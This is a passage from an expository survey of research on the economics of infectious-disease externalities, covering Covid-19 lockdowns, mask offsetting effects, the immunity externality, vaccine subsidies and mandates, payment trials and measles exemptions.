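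To separate the effect of legal orders from that of fear, Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island had a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the border in Iowa, did not. Visits to businesses fell sharply on both sides of such borders. The overall drop was 60 percentage points, and legal orders explained only 7 of them.

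Other patterns in the data suggest that fear reduced visits. Visits began to fall before most orders took effect, they fell further in counties with more Covid-19 deaths, and customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry. When governments lifted their orders, visits recovered only slightly. A follow-up covering later months, *Research update drivers of economic decline*, found effects of about 8 percent when states ended their orders in the summer and about 9 percent when some reimposed them that autumn and winter.

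The border comparison may miss part of what the orders did. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* points out that households may treat a lockdown as a sign of how serious an outbreak is. If an order in Illinois also alarms people in Iowa, visits fall on both sides, and anyone comparing the two would attribute that whole drop to fear. The evidence across countries is more mixed. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, studied economic growth in 42 countries during the first nine months of 2020. Death rates were important in some of their regressions, but the strictness of lockdowns mattered more in those that followed countries over time.

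Even if fear caused most of the fall in visits, visits may not have fallen enough. Farboodi and colleagues find that self-interest can explain much of the decline in American social activity, but in their model, reducing activity further still yields a gain of $4,600 per person. The phone data cannot show whether the fall was large enough, because they record trips to businesses but not how many of those trips spread the disease or how many private parties people held.

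### Three arguments that the externality is small

Leeson and Rouanet (2021), in *Externality and COVID-19*, argue that economists have exaggerated infection externalities, for three reasons.

**Healthy people limit their own risky behaviour.** Someone who stands close to strangers raises her own risk of infection, and that risk grows as the disease spreads, so she has a reason to hold back. A factory that dumps waste in a pond has no such reason, because it saves the price of a filter and loses nothing as the pond gets dirtier.

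Leeson and Rouanet accept that this restraint does not apply to a selfish person who is already infected. Healthy people become careful only after many others have caught the disease. The twentyfold difference in deaths in the German model already allows for this restraint. Restraint also weakens whenever infections fall, which Leeson and Rouanet give as a reason a temporary lockdown may achieve little.

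**Owners regulate their own premises.** Most shops, offices and restaurants have an owner who wants people to come. Customers go elsewhere if they find a shop too dangerous or its rules too annoying, so the owner has a reason to balance safety against convenience. Customers and workers who still come have accepted the remaining risk in return for something, such as lower prices or better pay. The supermarket chain Whole Foods, for example, paid its hourly workers an extra $2 an hour in spring 2020. Leeson and Rouanet consider an infection caught under these conditions a cost, but not an external one.

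This answers part of the problem well. In the dinner example, a host who wanted to attract guests would invite fewer of them, but he would have no reason to consider the people his guests meet the next day. Leeson and Rouanet call this a cross-site externality and agree that private rules deal with it poorly. A grocer who requires masks but lets in a crowd makes shopping riskier at every other grocer in town. Checking temperatures at the door helps a little, but it misses infected people without a fever.

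Infections that people pass on later account for a large part of the gap. In Quaas and colleagues' main model they account for all of it, because contacts grow in proportion to activity, as at the chess club. Better rules inside each shop would not close most of the gap. Public buses and family homes also lack an owner who competes for visitors.

If a person can avoid infection by wearing a protective suit, the risk of infection cannot cost her more than the suit does. Leeson and Rouanet conclude that Bethune and Korinek's figure of $286,000 is almost certainly far too high, because nobody needs to spend close to $80,000 to avoid an infection.

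The limit applies to each person exposed, and many people are exposed for each one who falls ill. Suppose a man with a cough walks through a crowd of 1,000 people and gives each of them a 0.1 percent chance of an $80,000 infection. Each person's expected loss is $80, and on average one of them is infected. If a protective suit costs $50, including the discomfort, everyone wears one, and the crowd spends $50,000 to avoid an expected loss of $80,000. If it costs $200, nobody wears one, and the crowd loses $80,000 on average. Preventing the infection with a single suit would require knowing in advance who was going to catch it.

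People in Bethune and Korinek's model already avoid risks when doing so is less of a burden than bearing them, but their only way to do so is to go out less. Adding masks and other cheap precautions to the model would probably lower the $286,000 estimate, but it would not bring it to zero, because precautions are part of a disease's cost. Philipson gives the example of polio. By the time he wrote, it no longer infected anyone in the United States, but parents and doctors still had to vaccinate every child. Leeson and Rouanet criticise the estimate but do not offer their own.

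## When does protecting yourself leave others worse off?

A person who avoids infection usually protects other people too, because she cannot pass on a disease she never caught. That is the reason for subsidising self-protection. But sometimes self-protection harms others, and a subsidy then encourages something people already do too much.

### Masks and the time people spend outside

The offsetting effect is the extra risk people take because a measure has made them safer or made them feel safer. In the best-known example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had more accidents after the law required seatbelts, and that this offset the gain from accidents being less severe. A driver who speeds up because of her seatbelt is no worse off herself, since she could have kept to her old speed, but other people on the road face the added risk without having chosen it.

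Salanié and Treich (2020), in *Public and private incentives for self-protection*, applied this idea to compulsory masks. In the simplest version of their model, a person's chance of infection is

p = x × X × f

where x is the time she spends outside, X is the average time everyone else spends outside, and f is the risk from each encounter, which falls as people wear better masks. She stays out until the enjoyment from a little more time, u′(x), equals the added risk of infection, X × f. (The model measures enjoyment in units where an infection costs 1.) Since everybody is alike, X equals x, and the chance of infection becomes

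p = x × u′(x)

The mask no longer appears in the formula, so it matters only by changing how long people stay outside. A mask mandate reduces infection only if people respond weakly to the lower added risk of being outside. Similarly, a shop that cuts its prices takes in less money only if customers respond weakly. The added risk corresponds to the price, and the chance of infection corresponds to the total bill.

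Salanié and Treich measure the response with an elasticity, η (eta), which is roughly the percentage by which people increase their time outside when the added risk falls by 1 percent. If η is below 1, a mandate reduces infection. If η is above 1, the mandate increases it, however good the masks are and whomever they protect. Suppose masks halve the risk from each encounter. If nobody changed their behaviour, infections would fall by half. With a constant η, the model gives these results instead:

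| η | Time outside | Chance of infection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 26% | down 21% |
| 1 | up 41% | no change |
| 2 | up 59% | up 26% |

When everyone spends more time outside, each person's chance of infection rises with the square of that time, because each person is out for longer and meets a bigger crowd. A 41 percent increase in time outside therefore cancels the benefit of a mask that halves the risk. The actual increase may well be smaller. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) found that residents spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average after American states and counties ordered people to wear masks. The study could not determine whether transmission rose or fell overall.

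Whether the government should encourage masks is a separate question, because people also enjoy going out. Even at η = 2, a mask that was free and no trouble to wear would make everyone better off in this model, since the extra outings would benefit them more than the extra illness would harm them. But real masks are a nuisance, and each person already weighs the nuisance against her own protection. The government has a reason to encourage her to wear a mask more than she otherwise would only if doing so makes other people better off.

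Salanié and Treich find that it is good when η is no higher than the ratio of the protection a mask gives other people to the protection it gives the wearer. Take a mask that protects both equally, so that the ratio is 1. At η = 0.5, for every 10 infections that slightly better masks prevent by protecting others, the busier streets add about 7, and the government should encourage masks. At η = 2, the busier streets add about 13, and it should not. If the mask protects others three times as well as the wearer, the figure at η = 2 is about 9, and encouragement is right again, even though total infections rise. (More general versions of the model change this second threshold, but a mandate still reduces infection only if η is below 1.)

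A government may sometimes have reason to encourage a mask that protects only its wearer, although this test implies it never should. The model covers a single period and does not track who is infected, so it leaves out the later infections that a protected person avoids causing. Those avoided infections are why Pastor-Satorras and Castellano, who held behaviour fixed, found self-protecting measures so useful to the community. A full answer would need both effects in one model, which Salanié and Treich leave for future work.

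The offsetting effect is also a problem only if the government can't influence how much people go out. A government that can do so can require masks and limit crowds together, so that the mask requirement no longer leads to more people going out. Salanié and Treich suggest this may be why many governments used both measures.

### Caution that prolongs an epidemic

If there is no vaccine and the disease can't be eradicated, an outbreak ends when enough people have become immune through infection, so a person who avoids infection leaves someone else to be infected instead. Economists call this the immunity externality.

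The harm that self-protection does to others matters most when some people face much more danger than the rest. Suppose R starts at 2, so herd immunity requires half the population to be immune. Two-thirds of people are young and at little risk, and the rest are old and stay at home until the danger has passed. If the young live normally among themselves, then under the SIR equations about 80 percent of them eventually get infected, or 53 percent of the whole population. The old can then come out safely, because the disease can no longer spread widely.

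Now suppose the young are careful enough to bring R down to 1.2. The outbreak grows at a fifth of its former speed, so the old stay in for much longer. About 31 percent of the young catch the disease, which makes only 21 percent of the population immune. When everyone returns to normal life, R is still about 1.6, and the outbreak starts again with the old exposed to it. By being careful, the young have spared many of their own group a mild illness but left the old worse off.

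The example assumes that the old can be kept apart from the young, which is difficult for anyone who lives with family or needs a carer. It also assumes there is no vaccine. If one arrives between the two waves, the caution of the young will have prevented many infections and only kept the old indoors somewhat longer.

The same cause explains the "rat race to shield", the excessive shielding that Garibaldi and colleagues found for severe diseases with no vaccine in prospect. In their model, self-interested caution already brings total infections close to the minimum needed for herd immunity, so further caution mostly shifts infections from one person to another.

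*Economic Incentives in the Socially Optimal Management of Infectious Disease* (2018) compares two effects of private precautions, which reduce the number of people who fall ill but prolong the epidemic. If a disease is not very infectious or the illness is short, society may gain from more caution. If it is highly infectious or long lasting, society may do better to discourage caution by making illness less burdensome for the people who catch it, because a short, intense epidemic is then preferable to a long, mild one. For diseases in between, the answer depends on how prevalence and duration interact, and R₀ alone is not enough to predict it.

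This is a reason to discourage precautions only under three fairly demanding conditions. First, recovery must bring lasting immunity, because otherwise there is nothing to gain from getting the epidemic over with. Second, no vaccine or good treatment can be close. Third, hospitals must be able to cope with a higher peak. Covid-19 did not meet the second condition, and for much of 2020 it was unclear in many places whether the third was met.

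How long people must wait for a vaccine also affects how much voluntary caution achieves. In the model in *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics* (2026), distancing does the most good when the time between detecting an outbreak and mass vaccination is neither very short nor very long. If the wait is very short, infection never becomes common enough for distancing to make much difference.

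Moderate caution can leave people worse off than either strong caution or none. In *Controlling epidemic spread by social distancing*, Maharaj and Kleczkowski (2012) simulated 2,500 people on a grid, where healthy people cut their contacts when they noticed infection nearby. They scored each outcome by the infections prevented, minus the value of the contacts lost. Depending on the disease and the value of contacts, the best response was either to do nothing or to cut contacts drastically at the first sign of disease, which stopped the outbreak. The worst was to cut contacts too little to stop it, because people lost those contacts and the disease spread anyway. The value of one person's caution therefore depends on how many others join in, and a subsidy that increases caution only slightly could do harm even where a larger one would help.

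### When careful people leave the pool

In the immunity argument, cautious people harm others by staying susceptible. They can also harm others by interacting less. Kremer (1996), in *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS*, pointed out that when people with few sexual partners cut back, those still looking for partners are more likely to meet someone infected.

*When abstinence increases prevalence* (Heinsalu, 2019) describes Kremer's model, in which people are either high-activity or low-activity and nobody can tell which type a partner is. The chance that a random partner is infected is an average over everyone in the pool, weighted by number of partners, so a person with ten partners a year counts five times as much as a person with two. Each person chooses how many partners to have by weighing the enjoyment, which tails off as the number rises, against that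 chance. When the risk goes up, both types give up the same number of partners, which is a much larger proportion for people who had few to begin with.

Suppose 10 percent of people have ten partners a year, and 20 percent of this group is infected. The other 90 percent have two partners a year, and 2 percent of that group is infected. The chance that a random partner is infected is then 8.4 percent. After a health scare, everyone gives up one partner a year. The less active group now has one partner instead of two, while the more active group has nine instead of ten, so the chance that a random partner is infected rises to 11 percent.

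| | Infected partners per year, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Low-activity person | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| High-activity person | 0.84 | 0.99 |

Low-activity people have made themselves safer, but high-activity people face more risk than before, even though they too have cut back. Total exposure across the population falls at first, but it shifts towards the people who will pass the disease on to the most partners, which can make the disease more common in the long run.

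The pool of available partners becomes more dangerous when someone with a below-average chance of being infected leaves it, and safer when someone with an above-average chance does. A subsidy for having fewer partners would therefore be right for some people and wrong for others, and the government cannot tell them apart. Kremer adds that high-activity people may become fatalistic, thinking they will probably be infected whatever they do, and cut back only slightly or even take more partners. As the pool becomes more dangerous, more of the careful people leave, which makes it worse. Two similar societies could settle at very different levels of infection, and early public health work could determine which level a society reaches.

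Condoms avoid this drawback because they make each contact safer without removing careful people from the pool. Heinsalu shows that prevention and treatment always lower the risk in the pool in the short run, even after people respond by taking more partners. In the longer run, the extra partners can still raise infection rates. Kremer's earlier calculations, in *Can Having Fewer Partners Increase Prevalence of Aids?*, suggested that most people had so few partners that having even fewer would make HIV more common. He called the calculations preliminary, but concluded that public health messages would probably do better to promote condoms than abstinence.

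The behaviour is better documented than the harm. Heinsalu cites research on San Francisco, where gay men's average number of partners fell by a third between 1982 and 1984, while the differences between men grew because the most active responded least. He also cites a review of 13 trials of abstinence programmes, covering 15,940 young Americans. Most programmes had no effect, and one was followed by more sexually transmitted disease. These trials provide little evidence about harm to the pool of possible partners, since tracking only a programme's participants misses it.

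The argument also assumes that high-activity people can replace the partners who withdraw. In the example, the total number of partnerships falls by more than a third. If high-activity people shared in that loss, rather than each finding nine partners as planned, much of their extra risk would disappear.

Heinsalu extends the argument to ordinary social distancing. If a public appeal to stay at home mainly persuades people who rarely go out, the people still meeting each other are more likely to be infected. Closing schools and public transport reduces contacts directly, so it does not rely on the most careful people to respond.

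### Passing the risk to someone else

Some precautions mainly move a danger onto other people instead of reducing it. In *Cooperative and noncooperative protection against transferable and filterable externalities*, Shogren and Crocker (1991) studied protection against environmental harm and found that people protect themselves too much when they can transfer the harm to others, and too little when their protection filters or dilutes it.

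In a simple example, two farms sit on opposite banks of a river that floods whichever bank is lower. While the banks are level, each farm expects to lose $500 a year. For $300 a year, either farmer can raise his bank and send all the water to the other side. The first to do so avoids the $500 loss, but the other farm's expected loss doubles to $1,000. The second farmer then raises his bank too, making the banks level again. Each farmer still expects to lose $500 a year and now also pays $300. A subsidy for raising banks would only encourage this waste, while an agreement to leave them alone would save the two farmers a combined $600 a year. Shogren and Crocker find that the overprotection gets worse if the more powerful party can move first.

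Fleeing an outbreak can also leave others worse off. Suppose a family of four leaves a city where 1 percent of people are infected and goes to an island that has no cases. Their own risk of catching the disease falls to almost nothing. But there is about a 4 percent chance that at least one of them is already infected, and nobody on the island is immune. An infected family member could start an outbreak there, whereas in the city he would have made little difference, because many of the people he infected would have caught the disease from someone else anyway.

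A family that flees an outbreak leaves its neighbours with fewer people to catch the disease from, so flight does not only shift risk onto others. If the family is healthy, its departure may help everyone. The harm comes from arriving while infected, so a test or short quarantine on arrival deals with it better than a charge on leaving would.

### Equal limits for everyone

If caution helps others in some cases and harms them in others, a rule that requires the same caution from everyone will be wrong for some people. Fenichel (2013) asked whether such a rule could be worse than no rule in *Economic considerations for social distancing and behavioral based policies during an epidemic*.

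Fenichel used an SIR model in which people know their own health status. As in Kremer's model, the danger of a contact depends on who else is in the pool, and the safest people to meet are those who have recovered and are now immune. Suppose 60 percent of people are susceptible, 10 percent are infected and 30 percent are immune, and everyone has five contacts a day. Then 10 percent of contacts are with an infected person. If the immune people stay at home and everyone else carries on, the share rises to 14 percent. If the immune people double their contacts, it falls to 8 percent. Left to themselves, immune people live normally, but others would be better off if they went out more than they wanted to, and a uniform limit on contacts makes them go out less.

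Fenichel simulated a flu-like epidemic in which each infected person initially infects about 2.5 others on average, and a day of illness is as bad as losing two days of normal life. He compared what happens when a planner sets a different contact level for each health group, when a planner must set a single level for everyone, and when people choose for themselves.

| Who decides | Welfare, as a share of the best possible | Ever infected |
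|---|---|---|
| Planner, separate limits for each group | 100% | 0.1% |
| The same, but everyone keeps at least three contacts a day | 95.94% | 50.6% |
| Individuals who foresee the epidemic's course | 93.83% | 77.6% |
| Planner, one limit for everyone | 93.78% | 77.5% |
| Individuals who plan 12 days ahead | 93.60% | 82.0% |

The uniform limit does slightly worse than free choice by people with perfect foresight, even though the planner picks the best possible limit at every moment. It does slightly better than free choice by people who look only 12 days ahead, who are probably the more realistic comparison. When Fenichel tripled the cost of illness, the uniform limit did better than both, at 83.9 percent compared with 83.6 and 81.5 percent.

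These margins are mostly small, so the simulation is weak evidence that uniform distancing does harm and better evidence that it may achieve little. Fenichel also left out the cost of enforcing it, which could cancel a small gain. The benefit of treating people differently is much larger. Even when the planner must leave everyone at least three contacts a day, separate limits close about a third of the gap between free choice with perfect foresight and the best possible outcome. In that case the planner has immune people go out more than they normally would. Fenichel doubts that health officials would ever ask for that, since they can rarely be sure who is immune.

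## How well do taxes, subsidies and mandates work against infection?

The most direct remedy for an infection externality would be to charge people for the infections they cause. Governments almost never do this. Instead, they isolate the sick, pay for vaccines, close businesses and keep unvaccinated children out of school. Some governments fine people for breaking quarantine, but the fine doesn't depend on how many people the offender infected.

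### Why governments don't tax infection

A tax on infection requires knowing who is infected. Phelan and Toda (2021), in *Optimal Epidemic Control in Equilibrium with Imperfect Testing and Enforcement*, compare a Covid-19 death rate of about 0.27 percent among all infected people, estimated from antibody surveys, with a rate of 1.33 percent among people with a confirmed infection. If official figures captured most of the deaths, testing found only about one infection in five, and a tax on confirmed cases would have missed the rest.

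It is hard to tell who infected whom, since a woman who falls ill on Friday may have shared a room or a bus with hundreds of people that week. A government could avoid this problem by charging infected people for the expected harm of going out, whether or not anyone falls ill. But it would still need to know who is infected, and the charge would give people a reason not to find out whether they are.

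In another version of the dinner for ten, all the guests have tested negative. The host has a 1 percent chance of being infected, and the dinner would do $40,000 of harm if he is. The evening is worth $100 to him. A $40,000 charge for giving the dinner after a positive test would make him cancel. But he would then lose the evening, and he would gain nothing from a negative test, so if he is selfish and no treatment exists, he skips the test, gives the dinner and pays nothing. Paying infected people to isolate would give him a reason to test, though it would also reward anyone who fakes a positive result.

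The alternative is to apply the same tax or subsidy to everyone's activity. In *Rational social distancing policy during epidemics with limited healthcare capacity*, Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2022) show that a government could in theory use this approach to align people's behaviour exactly with its own aims. They also criticise earlier models for assuming that these schemes cost nothing because the government hands the revenue back. Someone has to administer the scheme and monitor what people do, and raising public money distorts the rest of the economy. When they include such costs, the best policy varies less over time.

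### What a government can enforce

Phelan and Toda ask how the best policy changes when tests miss some infections and the government may not be able to enforce its rules for long. Like Vandenbroucke, they separate the static externality (the effect on others' risk today) from the dynamic one (the effect on how common the disease is later).

A government that can enforce a lockdown for only a few days can barely change the later course of the epidemic, so only the static externality matters to it. Phelan and Toda prove that such a government never wants undiagnosed people to be more active than they choose, and never wants to cut their activity by more than half. The limit of one half comes from the same doubling as in the dinner table example.

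How much the government wants to restrict people depends on how many are infected without knowing it. If tests found every infection, undiagnosed people could not infect others today, so a short lockdown for them would achieve nothing beyond the caution they already choose.

A government that can enforce its rules indefinitely also considers the dynamic externality, which can favor the opposite policy. If a vaccine is likely within about a year, the government starts restrictions early, changes them gradually and keeps them in place after people would otherwise have returned to normal. If a vaccine is a century away, it encourages people to go out early so that immunity builds up quickly, then restricts them later so that infections don't go far past the herd immunity threshold. Two governments facing the same outbreak could reasonably give opposite advice if only one expects to remain able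 to enforce its rules.

Lockdown brings modest gains in this model. When people decide for themselves, the epidemic does as much harm as a permanent drop in consumption of about 1.8 percent, and the best lockdown removes less than a tenth of that loss. At the model's discount rate of 5 percent, the saving is still worth up to about 3.6 percent of one year's consumption. One reason the gains are small is that the lockdown in this version doesn't apply to diagnosed people, who go about as usual.

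Quarantine does much more. With R starting at 2.5 and everyone else living normally, the reproduction number at the start of the outbreak is

R = 2.5 × [σq + (1 − σ)]

where σ (sigma) is the share of infections that tests or symptoms reveal, and q is the activity of people who know they are infected. Phelan and Toda set q at 0.4 for a strict quarantine, because 44 percent of onward infections in one study of Covid-19 happened before the first person had symptoms. If 40 percent of infections come to light, quarantine lowers R from 2.5 to 1.9. If all of them do, R falls to 1 and the outbreak never takes off. This is a best case, since the model assumes that isolation is no burden to the people in it.

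In the model, better testing without quarantine makes outcomes worse because people who learn they are infected stop being careful. Real people are probably more considerate, but the result is a reason not to pay for tests and leave the response to self-interest.

### How large should a vaccine subsidy be?

Vaccination is easier to subsidise than infection is to tax, because a clinic knows whom it has vaccinated. The right size for the subsidy is harder to determine. In *Optimal vaccine subsidies for endemic diseases*, Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues (2022) find that more contagious diseases need larger subsidies only up to a point.

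In the model, a disease circulates permanently and parents decide whether to vaccinate each newborn. When the infection level is steady, each case leads to one more, which requires the susceptible share of the population to be 1/R. If R is 2, half of all people are susceptible, whatever the vaccination rate. The other half have either been protected by the vaccine or caught the disease, so each additional person the vaccine protects means one fewer person who ever catches it.

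Suppose an infection costs $1,000 and the vaccine works for 60 percent of people. One more dose then prevents 0.6 infections, a benefit of $600, as long as the disease is still circulating. What changes with R is how much of the $600 goes to the vaccinated person. If v is the share of newborns vaccinated, the two parts are

benefit to the person = $600 × [1 − 1/((1 − 0.6v)R)]

benefit to others = $600 × 1/((1 − 0.6v)R)

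The expression in square brackets is an unvaccinated person's chance of ever catching the disease. If competing firms sell the vaccine at its cost of $100, the results are as follows. (The proportions are those of Goodkin-Gold and colleagues' own illustration.)

| R | Unvaccinated person's risk | Newborns vaccinated without a subsidy | Benefit of one more dose to the person | Benefit to others | Best subsidy |
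|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 0% | $55 | $545 | $100 |
| 2 | 17% | 67% | $100 | $500 | $100 |
| 6 | 58% | 100% | $350 | $250 | $0 |

At R = 0.9 the disease dies out by itself, so a vaccine helps nobody. At R = 1.1 it survives, but the risk is too low for anyone to pay $100, and nearly all the benefit of a dose would go to other people. At R = 6 the disease is so common that everyone wants the vaccine to protect themselves. A dose also does less for others, because someone whose vaccine didn't work will probably catch the disease from another person anyway.

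The best subsidy can be smaller than the benefit to others. At R = 2, each dose is worth $500 to other people, but a $100 subsidy makes the vaccine free, which is enough to eradicate the disease. At R = 6, each dose is worth $250 to other people, but a subsidy would achieve nothing because every newborn is already vaccinated.

The best subsidy falls at high R only if the vaccine is imperfect. In this model, the fall begins when R reaches 1/(1 − efficacy), which is 2.5 for a vaccine that is 60 percent effective and about 33 for one that is 97 percent effective. Measles is one of the most contagious diseases known, with an R of 16 to 18, but its vaccine is about 97 percent effective, so it is still in the range where the vaccine should be free.

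Among diseases that do the same total damage, the theory favours larger subsidies for preventing rare, serious ones than common, mild ones. *Optimal Subsidies for Prevention of Infectious Disease* (Kremer, Williams and colleagues, 2020) explains that people already protect themselves against common diseases, so they capture more of the benefit. It roughly estimates that a $600 subsidy would be worth paying if it persuaded one man to be circumcised and this cut HIV transmission by two-thirds. A later version, *Optimal Vaccine Subsidies for Endemic and Epidemic Diseases* (Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues, 2020), puts the justified amount above $1,000. Both estimates are crude, but they far exceed what existing programmes had paid participants, which was at most $15 beyond the cost of the procedure.

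That working paper also covers a new epidemic with limited vaccine. If R times the susceptible share of the population exceeds 2, the first doses do more good when one region gets them all than when every region gets a few, because a few doses barely slow such a fast epidemic. An equal subsidy in every region may then waste doses.

Subsidies work badly when a single company sells the vaccine, because the company raises its price as people become more willing to pay and so absorbs much of the subsidy. For a perfect, nearly costless HIV vaccine, with R at 4, Goodkin-Gold and colleagues calculate that a monopolist would set a price equal to half the harm of an infection. Half of people would buy it, and a quarter of the population would end up infected, compared with three-quarters without a vaccine. To get enough people vaccinated, the government would have to pay the company three times the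 lifetime harm of HIV for each course. For measles, with R at 16, it would have to pay fifteen times the harm of the disease. Negotiating a bulk purchase and giving the vaccine away would be much cheaper.

### When more vaccination doesn't make people better off

A mandate can raise vaccination without a subsidy. In *A Simple Model of Social Distancing and Vaccination*, mandates increase vaccination and reduce later infections but do not increase people's expected welfare.

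A vaccine mandate can eliminate a disease without making people better off. Suppose a vaccine gives complete protection and getting it costs each person $100 in money, time and discomfort. People get vaccinated until the expected cost of staying unvaccinated, in illness and precautions, has also fallen to $100. At that point everyone loses $100, vaccinated or not. If the government then requires everyone to get vaccinated, the disease disappears, but everyone still loses $100.

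The result in this case depends on the vaccine protecting perfectly, so that vaccinated people gain nothing from anyone else's vaccination. Each extra dose helps others only if they remain unvaccinated, and a universal mandate leaves no one unvaccinated. A mandate that exempted a few people would leave those few better off. If some people dislike the vaccine more than others, a universal mandate does harm, because the only people it compels are those for whom vaccination is worse than the risk of infection.

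Real vaccines usually leave some recipients unprotected, and some babies and patients can't have them. Crowded hospitals also affect vaccinated people who need treatment for something else. All of these people gain when others get vaccinated, so the result is not a general argument against mandates. It means a mandate's benefits have to come from protecting people the vaccine can't fully protect, or relieving hospitals and employers.

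Most vaccine mandates during the Covid-19 pandemic restricted what unvaccinated people could do rather than forcing them to get vaccinated. *Steady-State Social Distancing and Vaccination* (Avery, Chen and McAdams, 2024) models such a mandate as a minimum level of social distancing for the unvaccinated, assuming that immunity wears off and that people differ in how much they dislike the vaccine. In the model, the mandate always reduces infection but can either raise or lower vaccination, because restrictions make life without the vaccine less pleasant but also make the disease rarer, which gives people less reason to get vaccinated.

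Subsidies for social distancing can go wrong in a similar way, through offsetting behaviour. They make staying at home cheaper, so fewer people get vaccinated, and infection rises if demand for the vaccine is sensitive enough. In Avery and colleagues' model, by contrast, a vaccine subsidy always increases vaccination and reduces infection.

### Payments and certificates in practice

The best evidence on payments comes from a randomised trial in Sweden. *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2021) reports on 8,286 people aged 18 to 49, recruited between May and July 2021 as the vaccine became available to each age group. One group was offered 200 Swedish kronor (about $24) for getting a first dose within 30 days. Other groups received a nudge instead, such as listing four people who would benefit if they got vaccinated. The researchers then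 used national records to check who had been vaccinated.

In the control group, 71.6 percent got vaccinated within 30 days. The payment raised this rate by 4.2 percentage points, and by similar amounts among richer and poorer people. The three nudges together raised it by 1.2 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

A follow-up, *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, found no sign that payment made the vaccine look dangerous or weakened people's sense of duty, two effects critics had feared. It compared the paid and unpaid groups on whether they later had a second dose without payment, and surveyed their health habits, morals and feelings. A review of policies in several countries, *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, also found little evidence that financial incentives undermine vaccination.

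In a less encouraging German experiment, Sprengholz, Henkel and Betsch (2022, *Payments and freedoms*) asked 782 unvaccinated people in April 2021 whether they would get vaccinated for various sums up to €10,000. Willingness rose significantly only at €3,250 or more. These offers were hypothetical, whereas the Swedish researchers offered real money and recorded what participants did. The Swedish result is therefore a better guide to small payments made early in a vaccination campaign, though it provides little evidence about people who are still refusing months later.

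Certificates had larger estimated effects. In summer 2021, France, Germany and Italy announced that people would need proof of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test to enter many public places. *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake, health outcomes* estimates how many people would have had a first dose by the end of the year without these rules.

| Country | First doses at announcement | End of 2021 | Estimate without certificates | Estimated effect |
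|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 53.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% | 13.0 points |
| Germany | 62.5% | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 points |
| Italy | 61.6% | 80.1% | 70.4% | 9.7 points |

In each country, certificates account for slightly more than half of the increase. In Germany the effect became clear only in late November, when the rule was extended to workplaces. The third column comes from a model rather than from observing people without certificates, so these results are less certain than the Swedish ones. Other research mostly agrees that certificates raise uptake. *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake* reviewed 16 studies and found that 12 linked certificates to higher uptake, although some of those measured only intentions to get vaccinated.

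Local vaccine mandates seem to have done less than national ones. In *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes*, Melo, Neilson and Kemboi question whether mandates worked in nine cities, including New York and Los Angeles. According to The Microbiologist's *Did US cities' indoor vaccine mandates affect COVID-19 vaccination rates and outcomes?*, research on such mandates found no consistent evidence that they raised vaccination or improved health. This may be because people can avoid a city's mandate by eating in a suburb, while a national one is harder to avoid.

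Ordering people to get vaccinated had mixed results as well. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* compared daily doses before and after policy changes in eight countries. Doses rose after countries introduced certificates. After mandates, they rose for a while in Italy but declined steadily in Austria. Daily doses tend to fall anyway once most willing people have had theirs, so the Austrian figures are weak evidence that the mandate itself discouraged people from getting vaccinated.

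### School rules and measles

American states require children to have certain vaccines before starting school, but many let parents opt out for non-medical reasons. Hijano (2026), in *Non-medical exemptions and state-level variation in kindergarten MMR vaccination coverage, United States*, examined eight years of data on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. National coverage among kindergarteners fell while exemptions became more common. Hijano also compared exemptions and coverage across 39 jurisdictions in 2024–25. This comparison can't show whether easy exemptions reduce vaccination or whether places with many reluctant parents make exemptions easy.

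A measles vaccine mandate can allow few exemptions. With R at 16 to 18, about 94 percent of people have to be immune to prevent an outbreak. Because the vaccine works 97 percent of the time, about 97 percent have to be vaccinated. According to *Notes from the Field*, a report on the early public health response to a large outbreak that began in West Texas in January 2025, vaccination coverage among kindergarteners in the area ranged from 77.3 to 94.6 percent by county, compared with an average of 93.2 percent for Texas. Of the first 207 people with confirmed measles, 201 had no record of vaccination.

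By 17 April 2025, the United States had recorded 800 measles cases and three deaths that year, compared with 285 cases in all of 2024. *Measles Update* attributes 82 percent of the 2025 cases to an outbreak in Texas and two neighbouring states, which mainly affected close-knit communities with low vaccination coverage. A statewide average can hide such communities. If unvaccinated children were scattered evenly, most of their classmates would be immune, but parents who refuse vaccines often live near each other and send their children to the same schools.

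Texas health officials recommended that schools keep children without proof of immunity at home for 21 days after exposure to measles. The recommendation did not cover home-schooled children or those at unaccredited private schools, whose records officials had no one on site to check.

### Paying for enforcement

The policies that raised vaccination all relied on a record that was easy to check. The Swedish researchers used a national register, and restaurants in France and Italy could look at a certificate. Nobody keeps a comparable record of who infected whom, which is a large part of why governments reward or require precautions instead of charging people for the infections they cause.

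Payments are easy to enforce but go mostly to people who would have acted anyway. In the Swedish trial, about 76 percent of the paid group earned the $24, but only 4.2 percent did so because of the payment, so each additional vaccination cost about $430 in payments. Campos-Mercade and colleagues point out that the payments transfer money from the government to citizens, so society doesn't lose it. But raising the money does cause a loss. If each dollar of tax does 30 cents of damage to the economy, the loss is about $130 per additional vaccination, plus the cost of the vaccine and paperwork. That would be well worth it if an extra vaccination was worth even a small fraction of the $430,000 that Bethune and Korinek estimated for a population with no immunity.

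Certificates avoid the payments, but businesses have to check them, and unvaccinated people lose access to some places. Excluding them from crowded indoor events directly prevents some infections, which offsets part of that loss, but excluding them from outdoor café seating prevents far fewer. In January 2022, France barred unvaccinated people from open-air cafés and long-distance trains, and President Emmanuel Macron said he wanted to annoy them. Avery and colleagues treat such a rule as equivalent to a fine for being unvaccinated, which in their model both raises vaccination and reduces infection. Unlike a fine, the rule inconveniences people without raising revenue for the government.

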